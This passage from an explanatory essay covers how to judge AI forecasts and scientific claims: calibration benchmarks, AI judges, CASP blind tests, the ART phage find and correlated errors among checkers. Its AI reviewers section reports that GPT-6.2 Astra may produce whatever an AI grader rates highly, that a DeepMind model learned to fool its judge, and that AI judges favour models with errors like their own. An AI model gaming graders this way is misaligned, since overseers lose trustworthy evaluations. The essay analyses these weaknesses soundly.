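Judging a forecaster's calibration and discrimination takes a long record of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the hypotheses turn out true, so that about 70% of the hypotheses it puts at 70% are true. Discrimination is the ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

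The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. Here is how three imaginary forecasters would do on a set of hypotheses of which half are true:

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
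|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Says 2% for every true hypothesis and 1% for every false one | No | 1 | 0.48 |
| Says 80% or 20%, and leans the right way four times in five | Yes | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The second forecaster has the information to separate true hypotheses from false ones perfectly, but anyone who took its probabilities literally would dismiss them all.

If the penalty is the square of the gap, people minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks a hypothesis is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the penalty were just the size of the gap, saying 100% would be the best choice. A score that rewards honest probabilities in this way is called a strictly proper scoring rule, and developers can use one to train a model as well as to grade it.

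### EDB-Bio

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, graded language models this way on biology. They work mostly at Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, drawn equally from three kinds of data:

| Data | Form of the hypothesis | Counts as true if |
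|---|---|---|
| Drugs tested on cancer cells | Drug D raises (or lowers) the activity of gene G in cell line C | Activity changes in that direction by a factor of at least about 1.4, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 |
| Genes knocked out in cancer cells | Cell line C needs gene G to grow | Losing G is at least half as harmful as losing a typical essential gene, and G is more likely than not to be needed |
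| Human genetic studies | DNA variant S shifts trait T in a stated direction | The effect goes that way, with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

A real experiment had already tested each hypothesis. The researchers withheld its result and showed the model up to 16 other results, some closely related and some irrelevant. One hypothesis was that the melanoma drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included results showing that the drug had lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cancer cells and raised it by about the same amount in skin cancer cells. A different drug had not changed the gene's activity in the stomach cells, and three more results had little to do with the question. The hypothesis was true, but nobody could have been sure of that from this evidence, so a good forecaster would have given a probability that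 reflected the uncertainty.

Half of the hypotheses in each field were true. The models scored as follows, averaged over the three fields:

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, an open model, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
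| Ibis0 with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could clearly rank hypotheses, but their Brier scores were worse than if they had ignored the evidence and always answered 50%. Their probabilities were too low on average. The researchers recalibrated each model by stretching and shifting its odds to fit hypotheses with known answers. This removed most of the deficit and left the ranking almost unchanged, so the original probabilities contained useful information but were on the wrong scale. However, recalibration needs known answers from the same field, and a scientist working on a new kind of question won't have them.

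I suspect the test's design explains part of the problem. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug effects and 10% of the gene dependencies are real by these criteria, and Igoe and colleagues raised the share to 50% for the test. Someone who knew the original rates and said 10% every time would have a Brier score of 0.09 on the original data and 0.41 on the balanced test. A model whose probabilities reflected the original rates would therefore look badly calibrated here. The results fit this explanation, since Opus 5 scored 0.338 and 0.292 in the two fields where true hypotheses are naturally rare, but a respectable 0.202 on the genetic studies, where the database consists mostly of positive findings. The design can't explain all of the problem, because telling the models to start from 50% helped only modestly and made their rankings worse.

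Igoe and colleagues made the three versions of Ibis0 by training copies of Qwen3 on EDB-Bio's 96,000 hypotheses. They trained two directly on the Brier score. The third, a classifier, was the most accurate forecaster in the study. It was trained on cross-entropy, another strictly proper scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Reasoning in words before answering helped the original Qwen3 but not the trained versions. The classifier outputs only a number, so the grounds for its forecasts are the hardest to examine.

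Some of the model's advantage comes from familiarity rather than from weighing evidence. On the genetic studies, it gave the right answer an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence, and all 16 pieces of evidence added only five points. About half of the withheld genetic results had also appeared in its training material as evidence for other hypotheses. Removing every such case from the test changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorised answers can't account for much of the advantage. A more likely explanation is that the model had learned about neighbouring DNA variants, which tend to carry nearly the same signal.

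On the drug data, a much simpler program did about as well as two leading models. Igoe and colleagues trained a standard statistical method on the numbers alone, without the names of the genes, drugs or cells. It scored 0.221. After recalibration, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.219 and Opus 5 scored 0.223, so any biological knowledge in those two models gave them no visible advantage on this data.

The researchers questioned both models in July and August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Igoe and colleagues used two of these, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to help prepare the paper but didn't test them on the benchmark. Newer models may well do better, particularly at ranking, but more knowledge of biology wouldn't necessarily fix the mismatch of scale that caused the low probabilities.

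### Overreaction and order effects

For 768 of the test hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence piece by piece and asked the models for a probability at every step. The change in a model's odds at each step gives the Bayes factor it implicitly assigned to the new evidence. The researchers could then compare these factors with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true.

Every model changed its probabilities too much in response to evidence. Qwen3 without reasoning was the worst, with changes about eight times too large, measured in decibans. The classifier's changes were more than twice too large, since the evidence justified only 0.41 decibans for each deciban of change. In the example at the start of this section, a Bayes factor of 10 raised a hypothesis from 10% to 53%. If the evidence justified only 41% as many decibans, the correct factor would be about 2.6 and the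 correct probability 22%. Ibis0 without reasoning came closest to the correct size, at 0.89 decibans per deciban of change. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem for models that answer in words, because such models vary from one answer to the next and the method counts that variation as a reaction to evidence. The classifier gives the same answer every time, so variation does not inflate its figure.

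The classifier can jump around too much and still have the best Brier score. A forecaster's probabilities can be good on average even if they move too much as evidence arrives, particularly when its starting point is good. The jumps would do more harm to someone who stops as soon as the probability crosses a threshold than to someone who waits for all the evidence.

The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either. To test this, the researchers placed the same strong piece of evidence at different positions in a list of ten. The classifier gave it about one deciban more weight when it came first, enough to turn 50% into 56%. Position had no measurable effect on the weight GPT-5.6 Sol gave it, and Opus 5 gave it very slightly more weight when it came later. The leading models were also fairly consistent when a result was paired with a made-up result of the same size in the opposite direction.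 Order is a minor problem for these models compared with the scale of their probabilities.

Good probabilities should also help a machine choose experiments. If a model can predict the likely results of an experiment and how each would change its probability, it can pick the experiment expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Using the classifier to do this, Igoe and colleagues gained about 2.5 times as much information from the first experiment as when they asked Opus 5 to choose. But they measured information by how much the classifier's own probabilities changed, which their method was designed to maximise, and those probabilities change too much in response to results. Measured by how quickly the probability of the right answer rose, the method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than Opus 5.

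### Calibration transfers but ranking doesn't

A trained forecaster would be much more valuable if it also worked in fields it hadn't trained on. Igoe and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on two of their three fields and testing it on the third. It scored 0.254 on the drug data, 0.234 on the gene knockouts and 0.299 on the genetic studies, so it beat a constant forecast of 50% only on the gene knockouts.

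They then separated the score into its parts. Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration survived the move to a new field, but almost none of the improvement in ranking did. The model's probabilities were still roughly the right size overall, but training had made them almost no better at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones in the new field. The researchers acknowledge that the design may explain some of the surviving calibration, because half of the hypotheses in each of the three fields were true. A model could become much better calibrated just by learning that proportion, which would be wrong almost everywhere outside the benchmark.

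### SciPredict

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) mostly gave models only a description of the experiment, without the results from similar experiments that EDB-Bio provided. Subject experts wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025 so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. The researchers also turned off web search. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a short explanation.

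The 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got between 14% and 26% right. Human experts answering in their own specialities got about 20%. Both results are poor, especially since 40% of the questions offered only three or four options, and guessing on those alone would have given an overall score of 10% to 13%.

Unlike the models, the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. They must have given the highest rating to at most a quarter of the questions, or their overall accuracy would have been above 20%. Still, a laboratory could use such forecasts to skip some experiments. The models were right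 about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their ratings of confidence and difficulty were no better at indicating which answers were right.

Surprisingly, the models were also more accurate on questions that the experts rated as more predictable, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this difference. Until models improve at this, a laboratory could get the forecast from a model and ask a specialist whether to rely on it.

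Models also had trouble identifying the information they needed. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three points on average, and part of that gain came from restating facts the models already had. Background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered accuracy.

### AI judges and scientists' own judgments

Most AI-generated hypotheses cannot be checked against a withheld experimental result, so researchers often ask another AI to judge which ones deserve attention. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with human scientists in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle behind each, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the preprint's own. They then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate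 some of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to pursue them. After removing careless answers, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Three AI systems rated hypotheses on the same scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings did not correlate with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The scientists gave weak ideas very low marks, but the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, even when encouraged to use extreme scores. The AI judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 for novelty and the human ones 6.2.

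When generating hypotheses, the models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Researchers did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where researchers had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suspect this is partly because negative findings often go unpublished. If machines search only among the hypotheses they generate, even a perfect forecaster would seldom have a hypothesis of no effect to evaluate.

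The title is too broad to describe AI forecasts in general. In EDB-Bio, the models leaned towards "no" and gave probabilities that were too low. Several differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. EDB-Bio's models saw measurements and a strict numerical criterion that most real candidates fail, while the AI judges read a well-written idea with no data and no definition of failure. The judges were also older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

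Bao and colleagues also measured agreement with scientists' opinions, and nobody has run most of the experiments that would show whether those opinions were right. SciPredict's experts predicted four outcomes in five incorrectly, so a judge that disagrees with scientists about what is probably true isn't necessarily a worse forecaster. A judge that gives nearly every idea the same score is harder to defend, because its scores can't help anyone choose between ideas.

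### BrainBench and the earlier optimism

BrainBench, an earlier benchmark published in 2024 by Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues, gave much more favourable results. It paired each of 200 abstracts from recent neuroscience papers with a version in which the researchers had changed the result, for example by turning an increase into a decrease. Language models picked the original 81% of the time on average, and neuroscientists 63%. The models were also more often right when they were more confident, whereas SciPredict found that models' accuracy did not rise with their confidence.

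Much of the gap in accuracy comes from the format. A model choosing between two options can get 50% by guessing, and one of the options it sees is correct, whereas many SciPredict questions required the model to produce the outcome itself. An abstract also contains more clues than a description of an experiment, because its authors wrote the background and methods already knowing the results. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they removed that surrounding text, so the models were using it.

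BrainBench and SciPredict probably disagree about confidence because they measured it differently. BrainBench calculated how predictable each of two texts was to the model, took the more predictable one as the model's answer, and used the size of the difference as its confidence. SciPredict asked the models to state their confidence on a five-point scale. Igoe and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, note that large models can be reasonably well calibrated when researchers read probabilities from their internal calculations, and that training them to be agreeable assistants tends to make their calibration worse. A model may therefore contain usable information about its reliability but fail to report it when asked. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both methods on the same questions with the same models, which would be a fairly cheap experiment.

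### Predicting which findings will replicate

The oldest of these forecasting tasks is to predict whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question finds the same effect. A finding can have a low p-value and still fail to replicate, and repeating every study would cost far too much. People are fairly good at predicting which findings will replicate. When researchers in psychology and economics bet on 103 replications, the betting markets correctly predicted 73% of the outcomes.

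In 2019 Adam Altmejd, Anna Dreber and colleagues trained a statistical model on 131 pairs of original studies and replications. On studies left out of its training, it was right 70% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.77, about as accurate as prediction markets. Its most useful predictors were easy to understand. Findings replicated more often when they had large samples and large effects, and when they were simple effects rather than interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In 2020 Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi trained a model on the words of the papers, and it was right 65–78% of the time on several sets of new studies. The text predicted replication better than the reported statistics did, but it is much less clear why. They found no sign that the model relied on the topic, the journal or boastful words such as "remarkable".

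DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called SCORE in 2019 to find out whether machines could rate claims in the social and behavioural sciences as well as experts, but faster and more cheaply. Some teams collected claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 and repeated a sample of the studies, others gathered expert forecasts, and others built the machines. About half of the papers they tested held up, a rate that reflects the state of the literature rather than the design of a benchmark. A forecaster who always said 50% would again have a Brier score of about 0.25.

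A SCORE team at Penn State built an artificial betting market in which the traders were small programs trained on past replications. Each program traded only on papers similar to those it had learned from. In a test on earlier replication projects, the market was usually right about the papers it priced, but it gave no forecast for most papers because too few programs traded on them. This makes it a poor tool for scoring the whole literature, but it does show readers which papers the market has too little basis to forecast. SciPredict's models gave no such guide, because their more confident forecasts were no more reliable than the rest.

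## How can an empirical conclusion be checked when its reasoning cannot be followed?

Calibration describes a forecaster's answers as a group, but a doctor or an engineer usually has to decide about a single conclusion. If that conclusion were a theorem, they could use a kernel to check its proof, but no program checks claims about the world in the same way.

### Why no kernel exists for claims about the world

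Lean accepts a proof when the theorem follows from the assumptions, but scientific theories don't follow from data. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) explain in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* that scientists instead derive predictions from a theory and prefer the theory that predicts best. Any finite set of measurements fits more than one theory, so a proof checker couldn't derive the right one even from every measurement ever made.

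Medvedev and colleagues built a system that uses Lean for as much of the work as possible. A language model proposes a mathematical model of the situation and lists its assumptions, a person approves or rejects them, and Lean checks everything that follows. In one of their test problems, someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50 and wants to know how likely the next one is to be black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A short answer in words can sound complete without stating that the drawn balls stay out of the box or specifying the full distribution across boxes, which the average and standard deviation don't determine. The language model has to write down both assumptions to get a proof through Lean.

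Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved this problem and three others, about fish in a lake, salt in heating water and a cooling cup of coffee. Their proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines, of which a person had to read between 16 and 97 lines. This is a useful reduction in reading, although the problems were simple. The person still has to judge the assumptions, because Lean would have accepted the coffee proof even if a model had chosen the wrong law of heat loss.

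Different fields check claims in different ways. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, mentions reproducible experiments in physics, laboratory tests in biology and clinical trials in medicine, and says that no universal framework covers them all. But most of these checks compare a claim's consequences with what happens, so they work even if no one can follow the reasoning behind the claim.

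### Blind prediction

If a machine correctly predicts a result it had no access to, it can't have copied the answer or adjusted its theory to fit. Biologists have run a contest on this principle since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which tests predictions of the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Finding the order of the amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take a laboratory years, so people have long wanted to calculate the shape from the order.

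Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not published, or will soon measure. They release only the order of the amino acids, and entrants have at most a few weeks to submit predictions. A group may submit up to five shapes for each protein but has to mark one as its first choice, so it can't pick its best attempt afterwards. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing which group made each prediction.

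The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of these four percentages, so 70%, 90%, 100% and 100% would give a score of 90. The organisers regard a prediction that scores about 90 as roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

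On the hardest proteins, the winning score was about 40 in 2016 and a little under 60 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the company DeepMind, had a median score of 87 on these proteins and 92.4 on all of them. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow how it gets from a particular chain to a particular shape, but the assessors could score its predictions without following this.

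One of them, Andrei Lupas, set an extra test to rule out cheating. His laboratory had tried for ten years to work out the shape of one protein from its X-ray data, without success. Nobody knew the shape, so nobody could have leaked it to DeepMind. Using AlphaFold's prediction, his group made sense of the data in about half an hour.

CASP measures accuracy on the kinds of molecules in the contest, mostly ones that hold still enough for laboratories to measure. In 2022 the organisers added RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, and the four groups that best predicted its structure didn't use deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later compared AlphaFold's protein predictions directly with X-ray data and found that even some parts with the highest confidence scores were wrong.

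A blind test also needs an answer that will arrive soon, but where one is available, the test is more convincing than any analysis of old data. Entrants in CASP make their predictions before seeing the measured shapes, whereas Kosmos had already analysed the measurements that seemed to confirm its gene CDO1.

### How much a clean record proves

DeepMind has published AlphaFold's predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories will never measure most of them, so people who use these predictions rely on how accurate AlphaFold has been for proteins that have been measured.

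Suppose people pick 300 of a machine's claims at random, check them independently and find no errors. If the machine's true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make it even less likely, so the checkers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If n checks find no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which is 10% for 30 checks and 0.1% for 3,000. If the checkers find one error among the 300 claims, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

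This limit applies only to claims like those in the sample. Checkers tend to choose claims that are easy to check, which may also be the ones that are easy for machines. If most of the 300 proteins were close relatives, one mistake about the family could affect all of them, so the sample would amount to only a handful of independent checks. The record also applies to only one version of the machine, so strictly an updated model needs a new one. To avoid the first two problems, checkers can draw claims at random from everything the machine has produced, after it has committed to its answers, just as the verifier in sum-check keeps her choices secret.

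Even a 1% error rate across 200 million predictions would leave two million wrong shapes, and the record wouldn't show which ones they were. Someone who plans to spend years developing a drug to fit one of these proteins would do better to have that protein's shape measured.

### A new experiment: the CRISPR-like repeats

A direct experiment can test a claim however the machine arrived at it, but a claim often has several parts that need different tests. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 23 September 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had found something unusual in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, for comparison, is a bacterial defence that people have turned into a gene-editing tool. It stores its targets in an array, a stretch of DNA in which a short sequence repeats at regular intervals.

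*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, then looked for similar known systems and earlier papers on the subject. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would have missed the pattern because such software sorts sequences by features that people specified in advance.

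They named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It has an enzyme, a partner gene and between 3 and 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long. The evidence for each part of the claim is quite different:

| Claim | A way to check it | Result by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats are there | Read the DNA | Anyone with the sequences can see them |
| The phage copies them into RNA | Look for that RNA during an infection | Confirmed |
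| The enzyme acts on that RNA | Put the two together in a test tube | Not shown |
| The system has a particular function | Remove it from a phage and see what changes | Function unknown |
| Nobody had noticed it before | Compare it with earlier work, including unpublished work | Disputed |

People can confirm that the repeats exist without reading 949 transcripts. The RNA is evidence that the repeats matter to the phage, and some of that evidence came from data other scientists had already published. Fifteen minutes after a phage infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, this RNA made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA. Phages copy most of their DNA into RNA at some point, so a small amount would have been weaker evidence.

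None of this shows what ART does. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), nobody knew in mid-October, and no later experiment seems to have settled the question. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes a widely shared complaint that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The complaint fits the history of CRISPR, where Japanese researchers described the repeats in 1987 and the experiment showing that bacteria use them against phages came 20 years later.

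The claim to have been first is harder to check than the biology. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his research describes "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. Mestre had kept drafts in a private Claude account, but Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations. He doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, but thinks people probably gave the search more direction than it suggests. Outsiders can't compare the two findings while his research is unpublished.

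This dispute affects what we can conclude about the agents from the find, but not whether ART exists. If the model had somehow already seen the pattern, its success would be like that of a CASP entrant who had already seen the measured shape, and would be poor evidence that similar agents will make similar finds elsewhere.

### Independent repetition and shared errors

Scientists trust a result more after a second group has repeated it, because the second group is unlikely to make the same mistake. How much more they should trust it depends on how unlikely that is. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first misses 100. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, it overlooks 10 of those 100, and the pair misses 1% of all the errors. If the two tend to miss the same errors, and the second overlooks 60 of the 100, the pair misses 6%.

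There are at least two ways to get that 6%. Perhaps a sixth of all errors are subtle, and every checker has a 60% chance of missing each subtle error but catches all the rest. In that case more checkers keep helping, though slowly. Or perhaps about 5.8% of errors are invisible to every checker of this type, in which case more of them hardly help at all:

| Number of checkers | Errors missed if misses are unrelated | If some errors are subtle | If some errors are invisible |
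|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.3% | 5.8% |

Nobody can tell the last two columns apart with only two checkers. Someone can measure how much the checkers overlap by giving them all the same set of claims known to be false and counting how many of those claims every checker misses.

The best-known experiment on shared errors used human programmers. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor, written independently by students at two universities. They ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But in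 1,255 cases at least two versions failed, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were unrelated. Some students had made similar mistakes in reasoning, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures in the same difficult cases.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and two colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (The 60% in the example above is a different measure, which covers all the errors that the first checker missed.) Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The larger, more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the same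 year Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the overlap may now be larger or smaller.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of different models making the same mistake. It tested five AI agents on 50 research problems in theoretical physics. One problem, about a relative of a black hole, resembled a published calculation for five-dimensional spacetime but was set in four dimensions. Google's Gemini and the Chinese model GLM both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without access to the web, Gemini, GLM and another Chinese model, DeepSeek, all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. A vote among those three would have favored the wrong method.

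Copies of one model are poor checks on each other because they tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies are better checks only to the extent that their mistakes differ. If a laboratory measures the same quantity with another instrument and agrees with a model, that is stronger evidence than agreement from a second model, because the laboratory shares fewer sources of error with the first.

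### AI reviewers

Laboratories can't test everything that AI systems propose, so developers would like an AI reviewer to weed out weak ideas before anyone pays for an experiment. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that autonomous research agents may multiply flawed methods without such a filter. Their SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 real research proposals, tests whether models can recognise a proposal whose method won't work.

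In TASTE, described earlier, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. This result is barely distinguishable from guessing, because the test had only 92 pairs and the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Other human researchers were estimated to agree 77% of the time, but that estimate comes from unusually clear cases, because Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements before settling on scores and kept only judgements held with "strong" confidence. One reader of the online post about TASTE objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

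Newer models haven't done better. When Sarah Wang reran TASTE in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, even though Astra is one of the strongest models at solving problems. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. If he is right, letting an AI reviewer choose among Astra's ideas would be risky because Astra might fool the reviewer, as Google DeepMind's model learned to fool its judge when there was no critic to object.

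Low agreement with experts doesn't prove that a reviewer is bad, because the experts may be wrong about which ideas are good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead checks how well models anticipate which earlier work researchers later build on and which problems they pursue. This avoids asking for opinions, but it still measures agreement with a community's choices, and a model could be right about a direction that everyone else ignored. *IdeaTaste* therefore also showed experts proposals that matched nothing people had done, without revealing where they came from. The experts rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the models hadn't anticipated. This comparison somewhat favours the human papers, because a published project has already proved feasible enough to finish.

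### When the human answer key is wrong

In TheoPhysEval, people were weaker than the best AI agent at solving physics problems. Physicists contributed 50 problems from their own areas of research, each with an unpublished answer that nobody could guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 49 with web access and 46 without it. With web access, it cost less than $3 per problem on average.

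Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, each of these answers turned out to be right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics? (2026)* also reports that expert regrading revealed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

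Once a machine is more accurate than its answer key, most disagreements between them will come from errors in the key. If the key is wrong on 6% of problems and the machine on 2%, with unrelated errors, they will disagree on about eight problems out of 100, and the machine will be right on about six of those. Someone who trusted the key would put the machine's accuracy at 92% instead of 98%.

Correcting a key only where the best agent disagrees with it can also introduce a bias, because the agent's score can go up but never down. The bias is probably small here, because the agent would match a wrong key only if it made the same mistake as the expert, perhaps by using the same faulty formula from the literature. A bigger uncertainty is that some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers had leaked. They also ran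 each agent only once, and 49 right out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 89%.

The physicists could settle these disagreements because each problem had a definite answer that they could recalculate, but nobody can calculate which of two research proposals is better. Chandra and colleagues note that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in physics research, after somebody has chosen a theory and a question worth asking about it. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, agents asked to invent new problems concentrate on details that people find uninteresting.

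### Hypotheses that nobody can test soon

Suppose an AI system concludes that a new type of nuclear reactor will have a serious accident less than once in a million years of operation. To support this at 95% confidence from the operating record alone, people would need about three million reactor-years without a serious accident. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000. Even a drug side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients to rule out in the same way, more than most trials enrol.

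When engineers can't test a claim like this, they usually rely on understanding the design. They list the ways a reactor could fail, test the pumps and valves separately, and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause an accident. The calculation can be wrong if failures share a cause, such as a flood that stops every pump, but other engineers can read it and look for what it leaves out. They can't do this with a machine's reasoning if it is too complex to follow. They can ask for a simpler argument for the same conclusion, with its assumptions written out as in Medvedev's system, or have another AI attack it in a debate. Either may work, but a simpler argument strong enough to support the conclusion may not exist.

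Another approach is to test an intermediate consequence of the conclusion, but that consequence can occur even when the conclusion is wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The benefit seemed so likely that some doctors thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. In a trial of patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, 63 of the 755 who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

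A conclusion can sometimes be checked against something that has already happened in nature. Nobody can wait 100,000 years to find out whether buried nuclear waste stays in place, but uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon worked as natural reactors about two billion years ago. The plutonium they produced moved no more than a few metres before it decayed. Oklo's rock and groundwater differ from those at any planned waste site, so this supports only part of the case for burial.

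People can also ask a machine to "predict" events that have already happened. This test is less reliable with a language model, which may have read about the events. A fairer test needs a model trained only on text written before them, though the people designing the test still know how things turned out.

Some long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the warming that followed. Another four had the physics about right but had assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, and they agreed too once the researchers corrected for this. The researchers could make the correction because the old projections stated their assumptions separately. If the projections had been single numbers from an opaque process, the researchers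 could not have distinguished these four from the three that remained wrong after the correction.

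## Is a result that nobody understands knowledge?

Blind tests, repeated experiments and proof checkers can give people good grounds for believing a conclusion whose derivation they can't follow. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief held on such grounds is knowledge. On the usual account, a person knows something if it is true and she believes it for good enough reasons. Few mathematicians still doubt the Riemann hypothesis, so the argument is about what counts as a good enough reason and who needs to have it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", which takes for granted that mathematicians know it is true.

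### Tymoczko's argument that some proofs are experiments

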